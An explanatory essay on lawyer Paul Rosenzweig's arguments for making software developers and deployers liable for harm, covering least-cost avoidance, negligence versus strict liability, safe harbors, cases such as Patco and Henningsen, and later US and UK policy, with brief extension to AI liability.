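# Paul Rosenzweig on Liability for AI Developers and Deployers

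## Paul Rosenzweig and why software makers rarely pay for harm

Paul Rosenzweig is an American lawyer and former Homeland Security official who has written since at least 2013 about who should pay when software causes harm. In the United States, the person harmed usually bears the cost, because companies sell software on terms that accept almost no responsibility for what it does. Rosenzweig thinks the law should move some of that cost onto the companies that write software and the companies that run it. Lawyers and legislators now face a similar choice over AI, where one company typically builds a model and many others deploy it.

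Rosenzweig's background is mostly in government and national security. He was a senior counsel on the Whitewater investigation of President Clinton and, according to George Washington University's *Paul Rosenzweig* page, the first Deputy Assistant Secretary for Policy at the Department of Homeland Security, from 2005 to 2009. He founded Red Branch Consulting, a homeland security consultancy. He also writes for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, whose *Paul Rosenzweig* page lists him as a professorial lecturer in law at George Washington University and a senior fellow at American University. R Street's *Paul Rosenzweig* page lists him as a former fellow of the think tank.

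Rosenzweig has made most of his arguments about liability in three places. In a 2013 post for Lawfare, he asked which party can prevent a harm most cheaply. In 2018 testimony to Congress, he discussed the legal standard that party should have to meet. In June 2023, he debated Jamil Jaffer, head of the National Security Institute at George Mason University, in *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem*, an online Federalist Society event about the Biden administration's plans for software. All three concern software and cybersecurity. The 2023 debate includes a few minutes on AI, but Rosenzweig appears to have published no extended proposal on AI liability. Most claims about what his approach would mean for an AI company therefore extend his argument about software, and he might not accept all of them.

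### The legal terms

Suppose a family buys an electric heater. One night it overheats, and the fire spreads to the flat next door.

Under negligence, the maker pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A Lawfare article on AI developers calls negligence a "fault-based theory of tort law". Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The family would have to show that the maker skipped a precaution a careful maker would have taken, such as testing the cut-off switch, and that the omission led to the fire. The standard of care is the level of precaution the law expects.

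Under strict liability, the maker pays even if it tested every switch. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of dynamite in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Someone who blasts rock owes compensation to a person hit by the rubble, however careful the blasting was. Makers of consumer products can face strict liability too. One reason, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, is that injured people may have no way to prove a specific careless act.

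Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm from defective products. The family could use it against the heater's maker and often against the shop as well. A product liability claim can rest on strict liability or negligence, depending on the defect and the state, so the three terms overlap. Product liability applies after the harm, through private lawsuits, whereas a regulator sets rules before the heater goes on sale. Lawfare draws this contrast in an article on applying product liability to AI.

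A safe harbor protects people and companies from liability if they meet a stated standard. If a legislature adopted a fire-safety test and barred lawsuits against makers whose heaters passed it, the family would lose against a maker that could show its test certificate, no matter what had gone wrong that night.

Software and AI usually involve more parties than a heater does. The developer builds and supplies the AI model or software. The deployer, which Rosenzweig calls the "implementer" when discussing software, is the organisation that uses it in its own product or operations. The user is the person or firm that uses the finished system. A third party is someone the system harms who has no contract with its developer or deployer. Rosenzweig's favourite example in the 2023 debate was Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company that hackers attacked in 2021. Colonial was a deployer because it ran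 software in its own operations, and the East Coast drivers who could not buy gasoline for four days were third parties.

### What the licence terms do

Rosenzweig said in the debate that under American law there was "in practice no liability at all" for software products and services, and he attributed this to the licence. A person who installs an operating system or an application accepts a contract by clicking through it or, in the past, by opening the shrink-wrapped box. Under that contract, the buyer takes the software as is and the manufacturer disclaims responsibility for the product, its installation and its operation.

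Rosenzweig conceded that this does little damage when the product is an operating system on one laptop. He was more troubled by large incidents, such as the hacking group HAFNIUM's breach of Microsoft's Exchange email servers and the attacks that exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source code. In both, he said, the organisations that used the software bore the losses. Deployers also rely on disclaimers. By his account, a customer who contracts with Colonial for deliveries agrees that Colonial will not be liable for software failures.

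"No liability at all" is a little too strong. Jaffer pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, has brought cases over poor security under its authority over unfair and deceptive practices. Those cases put pressure on companies, but a business that lost money in a breach cannot bring one. Jim Dempsey (2023) describes private claims much as Rosenzweig does. He wrote in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* that software licences disclaim liability whether the customer is a consumer or an operator of critical infrastructure, which suggests that even large customers have trouble negotiating the terms away.

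A disclaimer is a contract term, though, and a contract ordinarily binds only the people who agreed to it. The driver at the empty gas station never agreed to one. As Dempsey recounts, car makers once used the lack of a contract to avoid liability. They argued that they sold to dealers, so an injured motorist had no contract with them (no "privity") and could not sue. In 1916 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, rejected that argument in a case against the Buick Motor Company over a faulty wheel made by another firm. He held that Buick had a duty to inspect the parts because it had put the finished car on the market. Courts across the country adopted his approach.

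So a third party can usually get past both the disclaimer and the old privity defence but still lose. American courts readily hear negligence claims over bodily injury and property damage, but they are much more reluctant when a stranger has lost only money, as happens in most cyberattacks. (Jaffer noted that software rarely kills anyone, with exceptions such as ransomware in hospitals.) The third party must also prove who caused the loss. A criminal did the immediate damage, but the developer may have left a flaw in the code, and the deployer may have ignored the update that fixed it. Jaffer thought ignored updates were usually the reason hackers could still exploit old vulnerabilities. Tschider finds a similar combination with AI products, where contractual limits on liability distance the developer from the harm and the origin of the fault is hard to trace.

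When the moderator, Robert Strayer, asked why injured parties had not been able to use the courts, Rosenzweig replied that the obstacle was "almost exclusively contractual". That explains well why buyers do not recover, but it explains much less about the drivers. A law that only banned disclaimers would leave the drivers roughly where they are.

### The bank case

To illustrate the point about contracts, Rosenzweig described from memory a bank case from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers most of New England. He did not give the case's full name, but the details point to *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012).

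Patco was a small construction company in Maine that used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll. Its largest payroll payment had been $36,634.74. Over seven days in May 2009, unknown people used a Patco employee's ID, password and security answers to make six withdrawals totalling $588,851.26. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, leaving Patco $345,444.43 short.

The bank had bought a good security system and then disabled much of it. The software gave every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000, and customers had to answer extra security questions when the score passed 750 or the payment exceeded a set amount. In June 2008 the bank cut that amount from $100,000 to $1. Patco's staff then had to type their answers for every payment, which gave any keylogger (a malicious program that records keystrokes) many more chances to capture them. The change also meant that a high-risk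 payment triggered only the same questions as any other. Patco's scores normally ran from 10 to 214. The first fraudulent withdrawal scored 790, but no one at the bank was reading the scores, and no one called Patco.

Rosenzweig correctly described a strong login system that the bank ran badly, an alarm that did not stop the money, and a district court win for the bank that was reversed on appeal. But he got several details wrong. He said that a manager saw the alarm and told staff to send the money anyway, and that the whole account went to Romania. According to the court, no one reviewed the alarms, and the money went to the accounts of numerous individuals. The court did not mention Romania. Rosenzweig also guessed that the case had ended in a sealed settlement, but the press reported the outcome within days. Seth Koenig (2012), in *After Sanford company's money stolen, court rules banks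 are responsible if hacked*, reported that the bank had agreed to reimburse Patco for $345,000.

The larger difficulty is that *Patco* is an odd illustration of contracts blocking liability. Patco had signed a contract that made the bank liable only for gross negligence, and only up to six months of fees. Patco got its money back anyway, because its main claim rested on a statute, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted to govern commercial funds transfers. The bank ordinarily bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer under Article 4A. It can shift that loss to the customer if, among other things, the two have agreed on a security procedure that is "commercially reasonable", and the parties generally cannot change these rules by agreement. The judges held that the bank's failures, taken together, made its procedure unreasonable. They did not order the bank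 to pay, but sent the case back to determine what duties Patco might have had, and suggested that the two sides come to terms.

The decision gives weaker support to ordinary negligence claims, because the court upheld the dismissal of Patco's negligence claim on the ground that Article 4A already fixed the duty of care. The decision also has little bearing on developers, because Patco sued the bank, which was the deployer, and not the companies that had supplied the software. Patco's lawyer told Koenig that the program "was actually pretty good" and that the bank had no process for acting on what it reported.

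### The 2023 strategy and what became of it

The Biden administration also had in mind a statute that limits what parties can sign away, in this case for software. The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) recounts that the idea of software liability was already decades old when it returned to the centre of policy with the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), which Rosenzweig and Jaffer had met to debate.

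The administration promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop software makers "with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract" and set higher standards of care for software in specific high-risk settings. The law would also include a safe harbor to protect companies that develop and maintain their products securely. The safe harbor would draw on existing guidance, such as the secure development framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

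The wording on disclaimers is narrower than much of the commentary implied. A small vendor without market power could have kept its disclaimer, and even a dominant one might have been able to limit its liability, but not exclude it entirely. The White House aimed at companies that fail to take reasonable precautions rather than proposing strict liability, and it accepted that even the best security programs cannot prevent every vulnerability. It also ruled out placing the burden on end users or on open-source developers whose components are used in someone else's commercial product.

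Congress has not passed such a law. In the last days of his term, President Biden ordered companies that sell software to the government to submit evidence of secure development practices, but this is a condition of sale and gives injured people no claim. In February 2025, Dempsey (2025) wrote in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that it would normally be safe to assume the liability proposal was dead, but argued that the Trump administration had its own reasons to pursue parts of it.

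The administration has mostly gone the other way. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) promises, in a short passage on regulation, to reduce compliance burdens and "address liability". The phrase is vague, but beside a promise of lighter regulation it reads more like relief for companies than a new duty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that the 2023 strategy gave substantial attention to regulation and to shifting liability for insecure software, while the new one is largely a list of high-level priorities.

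In November 2026 the White House's AI task force recommended limiting regulatory liability for companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies newsletter relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith would get at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility. The recommendation would shield the victims of attacks, many of them deployers, from regulators, but it leaves open whether they could sue the developer of the flawed software. A Senate proposal seems to go further. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), criticized it the same month in EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* because it would limit both the liability of major technology firms and states' power to enforce the law against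 them.

Britain may be moving towards the 2023 position as Washington leaves it. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reported in October that the government will consult next year on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", its first formal commitment to look at the question.

In the 2023 debate, Rosenzweig predicted that Congress would not act soon and that courts would start to impose liability on their own. He also predicted that some states would pass cybersecurity liability laws within five to seven years, or by 2028 to 2030.

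## Deciding who should pay: the party that can prevent harm most cheaply

A court or state legislature that wanted to make someone pay for the harm caused by bad software would first have to decide who. In *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, Rosenzweig (2013) proposed choosing the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. He thought this was "probably the software writers and the ISPs" (internet service providers) rather than the people who use their products.

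Rosenzweig was responding to a series of five articles by Jane Chong, a lawyer and former Lawfare editor. In *Bad Code*, Chong (2013) argued that software makers knowingly ship flawed code because the law lets them leave users to bear the cost. Rosenzweig agreed and set out to provide the economic reasoning.

### Why the parties do not bargain

The argument starts with externalities, the costs or benefits that a transaction brings to people outside it. For example, sparks from a railroad's engines set fire to a farmer's hay. The ticket price covers fuel, engines, crew and a profit, but it leaves out the farmer's loss unless the law makes the railroad pay for the hay. Rosenzweig thought software prices also left out the cost of security failures.

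One person's security can help or harm others. Securing a laptop makes the network slightly safer for everyone else, but a good firewall may send the attacker to a weaker target. *Cybersecurity and Public Goods*, an earlier essay Rosenzweig wrote for the Hoover Institution, pointed out that the balance between these effects matters for policy, because governments usually subsidize activities that help outsiders and tax or regulate activities that harm them. The 2013 post describes both effects but goes on to discuss only the losses that prices don't reflect.

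The economist Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that making the railroad pay for the burnt hay, though the obvious remedy, is often a mistake. He saw the harm as reciprocal because protecting the farmer imposes a cost on the railroad, so the law has to choose which of the two to burden. He also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the choice would not affect what the two sides did.

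Suppose a farmer can move his haystacks for $1,000, while the railroad would have to spend $100,000 on spark arrestors. If the farmer bears the loss from fires, he moves the hay. If the railroad bears it, the railroad offers him a little over $1,000 to move the hay. Either way, the hay moves and nobody buys the arrestors. Coase's own example was a rancher whose third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbour's crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, the steer costs him $3. If he isn't, the neighbour would pay him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, so keeping it still costs him $3 in lost income.

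Rosenzweig concluded that with free bargaining "it does not matter where the law assigns the liability". That is true of what happens to the hay and the steer, but Coase said explicitly that the bargain changes who ends up richer, which would matter a great deal to a company that has lost money in a breach.

In practice, bargaining is expensive because the parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Rosenzweig added that one side often knows more than the other, and that many farmers along a railroad will struggle to act together even when they have more at stake than the railroad does. He thought software buyers had all of these problems. They accept a licence and its disclaimer because the maker has little reason to negotiate with any single customer, and the maker knows far more about the code. Chong adds that security flaws tend to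 stay hidden until a program is popular, and by then it may be the standard, leaving customers little choice. Third parties are even worse off, since no one could have gathered the East Coast's drivers to negotiate with Colonial Pipeline over its computer security.

When the parties cannot bargain, the legal rule determines who takes precautions. Rosenzweig proposes estimating as best we can who the least-cost avoider is and making that party liable, which should come close to what the parties would have agreed to in a free bargain. He calls this the last of Coase's insights, but the term comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, credits Calabresi's book with providing the framework and language of the modern debate over accident law.

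### The railroad arithmetic

If only one farmer is affected, the farmer should take the precaution, because it costs $1,000 and the railroad's arrestors cost $100,000. But each additional farmer adds another $1,000, while the cost of the arrestors stays the same. Rosenzweig wrote that the railroad should therefore pay if more than 100 farmers have affected land.

That fits the $1,000 figure, because 100 farmers would together spend $100,000. But at that point in the post he is using a different figure, the $5,000 a year that a farmer gives up by not growing hay near the track. At $5,000 each, 20 farmers lose $100,000, so the railroad becomes the cheaper avoider once there are 21 farmers.

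Even 20 farmers is too high a threshold, because the two costs cover different periods. The railroad installs the arrestors once, while each farmer loses $5,000 every year. If the arrestors last ten years and need no maintenance, they cost $10,000 a year before interest, which equals the losses of two farmers. At 5% interest, they cost about $12,950 a year. Either way, the railroad should pay for the arrestors if there are three or more farmers.

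A farmer would also choose his cheapest option. If moving the hay protects it, he has no reason to give up the crop. If he must move it every year at $1,000 a time, the break-even point is ten farmers, ignoring interest. If fires are rare, he might do best to leave the hay where it is. A farmer who expects to lose $300 of hay a year should not spend $1,000 to save it, so the calculation should count only $300 for him.

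These corrections don't change the principle, but they lower the answer in Rosenzweig's example from 100 farmers to as few as three. He could choose the numbers in that example, but for software he had only one of the numbers he needed.

### From railroads to software

That number came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. CSIS (2013) estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy $100 billion a year and led to the loss of as many as 508,000 jobs. McAfee, a security software company, sponsored the study. Rosenzweig suspected that fixing the code would cost less than $100 billion, but acknowledged that it might not.

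The comparison would be wrong even if both figures were reliable, because better code would prevent only part of the losses. CSIS counted stolen intellectual property, stolen business information, interrupted services, damaged reputations and the cost of security, along with ordinary cybercrime. Some of those losses begin with a flaw in a program, but others begin with a stolen password, as the theft from Patco did, and even flawless banking software might not have stopped that theft.

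The right comparison is between the extra cost of better code and the losses it would prevent. If better code prevented a tenth of the $100 billion, it would be worth at most $10 billion a year. To be the least-cost avoider, software makers would also have to be able to prevent those losses more cheaply than anyone else.

Rosenzweig had good reason to distrust the 2013 post's total of $100 billion, which covers losses to the United States alone and includes stolen intellectual property. In the Hoover essay, he called estimates of this kind "highly conjectural". He noted that a British figure of £27 billion a year consisted mostly of stolen intellectual property, with perhaps £3.7 billion in direct losses from fraud and identity theft. He applied a similar discount to a McAfee estimate of $1 trillion and got about $100 billion a year for the whole world, which he still considered a rough guess.

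Chong's series contains better evidence for his conclusion. Nobody can remove every bug. Chong cites an estimate of 20 to 30 bugs per 1,000 lines of commercial code, which would mean 800,000 to 1.2 million bugs in the 40 million lines of Windows XP. But most bugs do little harm. The security company Qualys found in 40 million scans that 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of exposure. If that is roughly right, a software maker could prevent much of the damage for far less than the price of perfect code. However, exposure is not the same as money lost, and the maker has to find the dangerous flaws before hackers do.

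If makers spend longer on each program, everyone waits longer for new software, a loss that neither the $100 billion nor the bug counts include. Rosenzweig accepted that this loss could be significant and suggested limiting it through "structured liability rules", a subject he took up in later work. He wrote that "we don't know the answer" to whether better code would be worth the expense and delay.

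### More than one party

Rosenzweig did not expect one party to be the least-cost avoider for every harm. He described cybersecurity as a bundle of goods that includes better code, personal firewalls and monitoring of the internet's main networks. An internet provider can watch traffic and block malicious programs more easily than its customers can, so it might be the least-cost avoider for some attacks.

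Rosenzweig thought it would be "unjust in the extreme" to make providers liable without giving them the authority to act, and providers believed that various laws limited what they could do with customers' traffic. But in his Hoover essay, he argued that federal privacy laws already let a provider monitor its network, within reason, to protect its own property, and that cautious lawyers were a bigger obstacle than the statutes. He saw real doubt, though, about whether providers could routinely share traffic data with the government. On his account, Congress might need to clarify the law more than create new powers.

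Monitoring also has a drawback that is hard to measure in dollars. Chong quotes the security expert Daniel Geer, who warned that making providers responsible means accepting close inspection of everyone's traffic. Geer thought leaving responsibility with users was the least bad choice. Chong thought providers could take on narrower duties, such as responding to traffic patterns that suggest an attack is under way.

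By 2023, Rosenzweig had shifted his emphasis to deployers. In the Federalist Society debate, he said the party that could prevent harm most cheaply was often the "third party implementer", meaning the deployer. He said it was clearly not the consumer and "probably isn't necessarily the coder, though in some cases it is". His example was Colonial Pipeline, which he said had "manifestly underinvested" in keeping its systems up to date because it would not have to pay for the drivers' losses.

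The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The 2013 post treats "end users" as one group, so it puts households in the same category as a pipeline company, which can hire people who understand why software needs updating. Chong's evidence about users mostly concerns ordinary people. Chong cites a survey of some 350,000 people in which 40% of adults did not update their software when prompted, and many did not understand why they should.

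Jaffer objected that an example like Colonial "really isn't about software liability" and warned that accepting it would eventually lead to liability for banks, hotels and McDonald's. He had a point about the argument's reach, because Rosenzweig's principle puts liability on whoever has the cheapest precaution and isn't limited to the software industry.

The principle works best when either party could prevent the harm alone. A developer who removes a flaw before release saves every customer from having to install an update. After release, the developer has to write the update and the deployer has to install it, so neither can fix the flaw alone. Making the developer pay for all the harm would give a fully compensated deployer little reason to install the update, while making the deployer pay for all of it could make the developer slower to write one.

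Legal writers have not settled how to divide responsibility between software makers and users. The Atlantic Council reviewed 123 writings on software liability and found that 40 discussed whether the user's own conduct, such as failing to install an available update, should affect liability. Nine endorsed the idea and two criticized it.

Deciding after an accident who could have prevented it most cheaply can also weaken the incentive to take care beforehand. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa 2007) models accidents that either of two parties could prevent. If the parties don't know each other's costs, they can't predict which of them a court will blame. Each party's precautions also protect the other from liability, so both take too few. In the model, regulatory fines work better because they punish carelessness whether or not an accident follows. This result counts against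 Rosenzweig's general preference for liability over regulation. But the model assumes an ideal regulator, free of industry influence, and parties who know little about each other, whereas a software developer and a large corporate customer can at least talk before anything goes wrong.

### Whether insecurity is an externality at all

In the Federalist Society debate, Jaffer also rejected the argument's starting point, saying that nothing in the marketplace suggested an externality. He argued that customers ask for more secure software, companies respond with frequent updates, and an industry in which he has worked and invested sells protection. He was open to evidence of a market failure, but he did not think that having less security than the White House would like was evidence of one.

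Jaffer described people paying to protect themselves, whereas an externality involves losses that fall on someone else. Chong gives a clear example. Hackers secretly take over large numbers of computers, known as a botnet, and use them to attack other people. Experts she cites estimated that 10% of American computers had been infected this way. The owners hardly notice, so they have little reason to pay to remove the infection. Colonial is a more mixed case, because the company earns nothing from a closed pipeline and so had some reason of its own to avoid a shutdown.

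The size of the problem probably varies by industry. In the Hoover essay, Rosenzweig cited evidence from the financial sector that private companies provide most cybersecurity adequately. Article 4A, the statute behind Patco's recovery, may partly explain this.

In the debate, Rosenzweig answered Jaffer by citing the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's list of the ten most routinely exploited vulnerabilities. He read out dates from 2017 to 2020 and said all ten flaws were more than three years old and unpatched. He also said programmers had known for 18 years about buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. He said nobody fixed them because fixing them was expensive and the people responsible did not bear the losses.

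Jaffer blamed owners for ignoring updates. He said developers had fixed the flaws, but owners worried that installing the updates would disrupt critical systems. If the law made owners pay, he said, they might take those systems offline.

That answer is a good defence of developers. If a fix exists and hackers still exploit the flaw, the cheapest remaining precaution is usually to install the fix, and only the deployer can do that. The list therefore supports Rosenzweig's earlier point about implementers much better than it supports a case against software writers. Even for deployers, the list is evidence of market failure only where outsiders bear much of the loss, as they did when Colonial shut down. A company might leave a flaw open because an outage during the update would cost more than the attack it expects, and if the company bears both costs, that can be a sensible choice.

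Buffer overflows are stronger evidence against developers, who write the error into the code. Chong calls them "entirely preventable". Programmers had known about the error for 18 years, but that is little evidence of what it would cost to remove it from millions of lines of existing code. Rosenzweig acknowledged in the debate that software makers were doing a better job than ten years earlier and that the field lacked good measurements. He said insurers could not tell whether one hotel chain was more secure than another. A court trying to identify the least-cost avoider would have the same difficulty.

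## Choosing the rule: reasonable care, strict liability and safe harbors

After deciding which party should pay, lawmakers and courts must decide what that party has to do to avoid paying. In 2018 Rosenzweig told Congress that if it regulated at all, it should use flexible standards and enforce them lightly. In 2023 he wanted courts to hold software companies to ordinary reasonable care. Both proposals include a safe harbor, which he came to regard as the hardest part to get right.

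### The 2018 testimony

In February 2018, Rosenzweig told a House subcommittee on financial institutions that there was good evidence of a market failure in data security but only "modest" evidence for any particular remedy (*Choosing the Right Cybersecurity Standards*, 2018). One of his examples was the credit reporting company Equifax, which exposed the data of more than 140 million Americans after failing to apply an available patch.

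He objected to rigid regulation because companies lobby for rules that suit them and agencies are slow. By the time an agency has collected public comments and reached a decision, he said, the technology will probably be obsolete.

He was almost as critical of litigation. Courts are expensive to run and use, and the expense deters some people with good claims from suing. It also encourages other suits that don't benefit society. Awards are "often randomly distributed", and lawyers can collect windfalls.

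He also criticized the Federal Trade Commission's security cases, which Jaffer later cited as evidence that software companies already face some liability. The FTC had brought more than 200 privacy and security actions. Most companies would rather settle than pay for a public fight, so they sign a consent decree, an agreement about their future conduct. Rosenzweig said that no court reviews these agreements and that some put a company under FTC monitoring for 20 years. Other companies have to guess from the settlements what the agency considers unfair. He quoted Judge William Duffey, who complained to the agency that its only guidance to companies was "you are not supposed to do what you did".

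Rosenzweig's advice was "first, do no harm". If Congress chose regulation, he wanted standards that scale with the size of the business, backed by light administrative enforcement rather than heavy civil penalties. He pointed to existing programs for electricity companies and chemical plants, and praised NIST for writing its standards openly and with industry's help. Companies that could verify their compliance would get a safe harbor from lawsuits and government action. He thought an explicit promise of protection would persuade more companies to take part.

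### What changed by 2023

In the Federalist Society debate, Rosenzweig called liability "a far superior alternative" to regulation. He repeated that regulators are slow and that large companies can capture them, and added that agencies often know less than the firms they oversee. Liability was his "middle way" between regulation and Jaffer's trust in the market. He had in mind the standard that courts apply to most businesses, which requires them to act as a reasonable person would.

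Some of the difference arises because Rosenzweig was addressing different questions. The 2018 subcommittee was considering standards for banks, and his advice began with "if a regulatory approach is chosen at all". The 2023 debate was about liability, which he had already favoured in 2013. He distrusted slow, mandatory rules throughout.

Rosenzweig did change his position on two points, though. In 2018 he cited NIST's work as a model. In 2023 he said that a company following NIST's cybersecurity framework was 18 to 36 months behind the best current thinking, because the government takes three years to update it. He also did not repeat his earlier objections to litigation, although lawsuits were still expensive. Jaffer raised a version of those objections when he doubted that "some old federal judge" or a jury could work out what good security requires.

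Rosenzweig's 2018 criticism of the FTC also poses a problem for his 2023 position. He complained that consent decrees add up to "an indefinite standard of reasonable behavior", and a new negligence rule would also start out indefinite. Courts at least publish their reasons, and the losing side can appeal. But companies settle private lawsuits too, and other companies learn nothing from a confidential settlement. The Atlantic Council notes that standards built case by case need many decided cases, each of which can take years, before software makers know what is required of them. A safe harbor would let them know sooner, which helps explain why Rosenzweig wanted one under either approach.

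### Negligence and strict liability in numbers

*Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2024) starts from the fact that software will never be perfect. Some harm will therefore remain even when the maker has done everything it should. The injured person bears that loss under negligence, while the maker bears it under strict liability.

Suppose, for illustration, that a program has a 4% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and that $50,000 a year of extra testing would cut the chance to 1%. The testing would reduce the expected loss from $200,000 a year to $50,000. Because that $150,000 saving exceeds the cost of the testing, a maker that skips it is negligent. If victims can always prove their case and collect in full, the yearly costs are as follows.

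| Rule and choice | Maker's expected cost | Victims' uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, maker tests | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Negligence, maker skips testing | $200,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability, maker tests | $100,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability, maker skips testing | $200,000 | $0 |

Under either rule, the maker does better by testing. The remaining $50,000 of expected loss falls on the victims under negligence and on the maker under strict liability.

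That $50,000 can determine whether the program stays on the market. If the program earns $80,000 a year before these costs, the maker keeps $30,000 under negligence and continues to sell it. Under strict liability, the maker would lose $20,000 a year and withdraw it. Withdrawal is the right result if the program is worth only $80,000 to everyone combined, since it costs society $100,000. It may be the wrong result if the program also helps people who pay nothing for it. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues for negligence over strict liability for large AI models, partly because of such benefits. Most earlier scholarship on AI liability takes a different view.

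Strict liability has an advantage over negligence with precautions that outsiders can't see. Suppose a further $20,000 code review would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5% and reduce expected losses by $25,000. A strictly liable maker would pay for the review. A maker under a negligence rule would pay for it only if it expected a victim's lawyer to discover the omission, and few lawyers know what a company might have found in its own code.

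A negligence court also needs figures like 4% and 1%, but the field measures security too poorly to supply them. Rosenzweig said in the debate that everyone knows two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) is better than a password alone, but not how much better or how much a company should spend on it. A court applying strict liability could skip that question, but an insurer would still have to answer it to set a premium. Rosenzweig described insurance as "the end result of a liability system", so he did not expect insurers to set the standards first.

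The legal literature is no closer to agreement. In the Atlantic Council's review, 97 of the 123 writings discussed product liability and 95 discussed negligence. Product liability had more supporters and more critics than negligence. Of the 86 writings that discussed both, only seven endorsed both. Writers who wanted to compensate victims were more likely to favour strict product liability.

Rosenzweig's choice of negligence suits his emphasis on prevention, but it limits when victims can recover damages. In his favourite example, the Colonial Pipeline hack, drivers left without gasoline would have had no negligence claim if the company had kept its systems up to date and hackers had got in anyway.

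Jaffer wanted an even narrower rule. Rosenzweig had at one point spoken of reasonable-man liability for "willful neglect", which mixes two standards. Jaffer said that if there had to be liability, he preferred the standard that punishes only willful bad acts. Under that standard, a maker in the example that skipped the testing through carelessness would owe nothing, and its victims would bear the full $200,000.

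### Cars and innovation

Rosenzweig compared software to cars at the start of the twentieth century, when a buyer injured by a defect usually bore the loss. Courts eventually found that unsustainable and made manufacturers liable for defects. He thought software liability was developing the same way.

Jaffer replied that liability would slow the industry down. He said that Europe had "crushed" innovation by imposing liability, and that the costs would favour established companies over start-ups, which can't absorb them. He thought cars had barely changed between the early 1900s and Tesla, while software had changed enormously because the government hadn't interfered.

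Rosenzweig agreed that European-style, top-down regulation would stifle innovation. But he said that reasonable-care liability had been part of the common law for 500 years, and that the steam engine, industrialization and the early technology industry had all developed under it. He added that Tesla had built its cars despite the prospect of liability.

Neither man offered evidence that could settle the matter. Software also benefited from rapidly falling hardware prices, so its faster progress is little evidence about the effect of liability. Cars did change before Tesla, gaining airbags and antilock brakes. Liability should encourage that sort of improvement, although regulators deserve part of the credit.

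The car analogy also creates a problem for Rosenzweig, because by the 1960s courts were holding manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. If software law follows the same path, it will end up stricter than the reasonable-care rule he defended. The Atlantic Council also warns that the comparison hides how varied software is, since the term covers both a pocket calculator app and a global cloud network.

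Rosenzweig conceded that regulation has one advantage for start-ups, since a regulator can simply exempt companies below a certain size. Under negligence, he said, courts would hold small businesses to small-business standards, much as people expect less of a small firm's data security than of Marriott's. The arithmetic supports him in some cases. If the program has few customers and its failure would cost them $500,000 instead of $5 million, the $50,000 of testing saves only $15,000, and skipping it is not negligent. But the result depends on the size of the harm, and a very small company can write a component that thousands of others rely on.

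Many such components are open source. Rosenzweig would put the duty on the company that builds them into its product. That company should list the components it uses and check that they aren't full of known flaws or the work of Russian infiltrators. Jaffer asked how a firm with three or four programmers could detect a Russian intelligence operation. Under a reasonable-care rule, the firm probably wouldn't have to, but it might still have to pay a lawyer to establish that, a cost Rosenzweig had recognized in 2018.

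### Courts before Congress

Rosenzweig saw little interest in liability in Congress and guessed that "New Jersey or California" would eventually change the rules. He again drew on the history of cars. In his account, courts refused to enforce the manufacturers' contracts, and the manufacturers then asked for regulation to avoid lawsuits under 51 different sets of rules.

Rosenzweig's description of the decisive case fits *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1960. He called it *California v. Greenwood*, which is a 1988 U.S. Supreme Court decision that lets police search without a warrant rubbish left out for collection. In *Henningsen*, Claus Henningsen had bought a Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, the steering wheel spun in her hands at about 20 miles an hour and the car hit a wall. The purchase form limited the responsibility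 of the manufacturer, Chrysler, to replacing defective parts within 90 days or 4,000 miles. Buyers could not get better terms elsewhere, because the manufacturers' trade association had written the form and its members included the three largest car makers, which built 93.5% of the country's cars. The court refused to let Chrysler rely on that limit.

In an account of the ruling, the New Jersey Courts call it "history-making" and describe car warranties of the period as "contracts of adhesion", standard forms that a buyer can only take or leave. Rosenzweig used the same phrase in the debate. The case name he gave may be a mistake for *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, the 1963 case in which California's highest court adopted strict liability for defective products. That would also explain why he picked those two states.

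A software buyer who clicks "I agree" is in much the same position as Henningsen, but Henningsen's car crashed, and most software failures cause only financial loss. Many states have an economic loss rule, which bars product liability claims for purely financial losses beyond what the contract allows. A court that followed *Henningsen* and struck out the disclaimer might still have to relax that rule before a business could recover much.

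So far the prediction has held up only in part. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide computer outage, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Congress has not acted, but according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), a Georgia state judge allowed Delta to try to prove that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. However, gross negligence is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, and Delta was a large customer, so the ruling does little for its stranded passengers.

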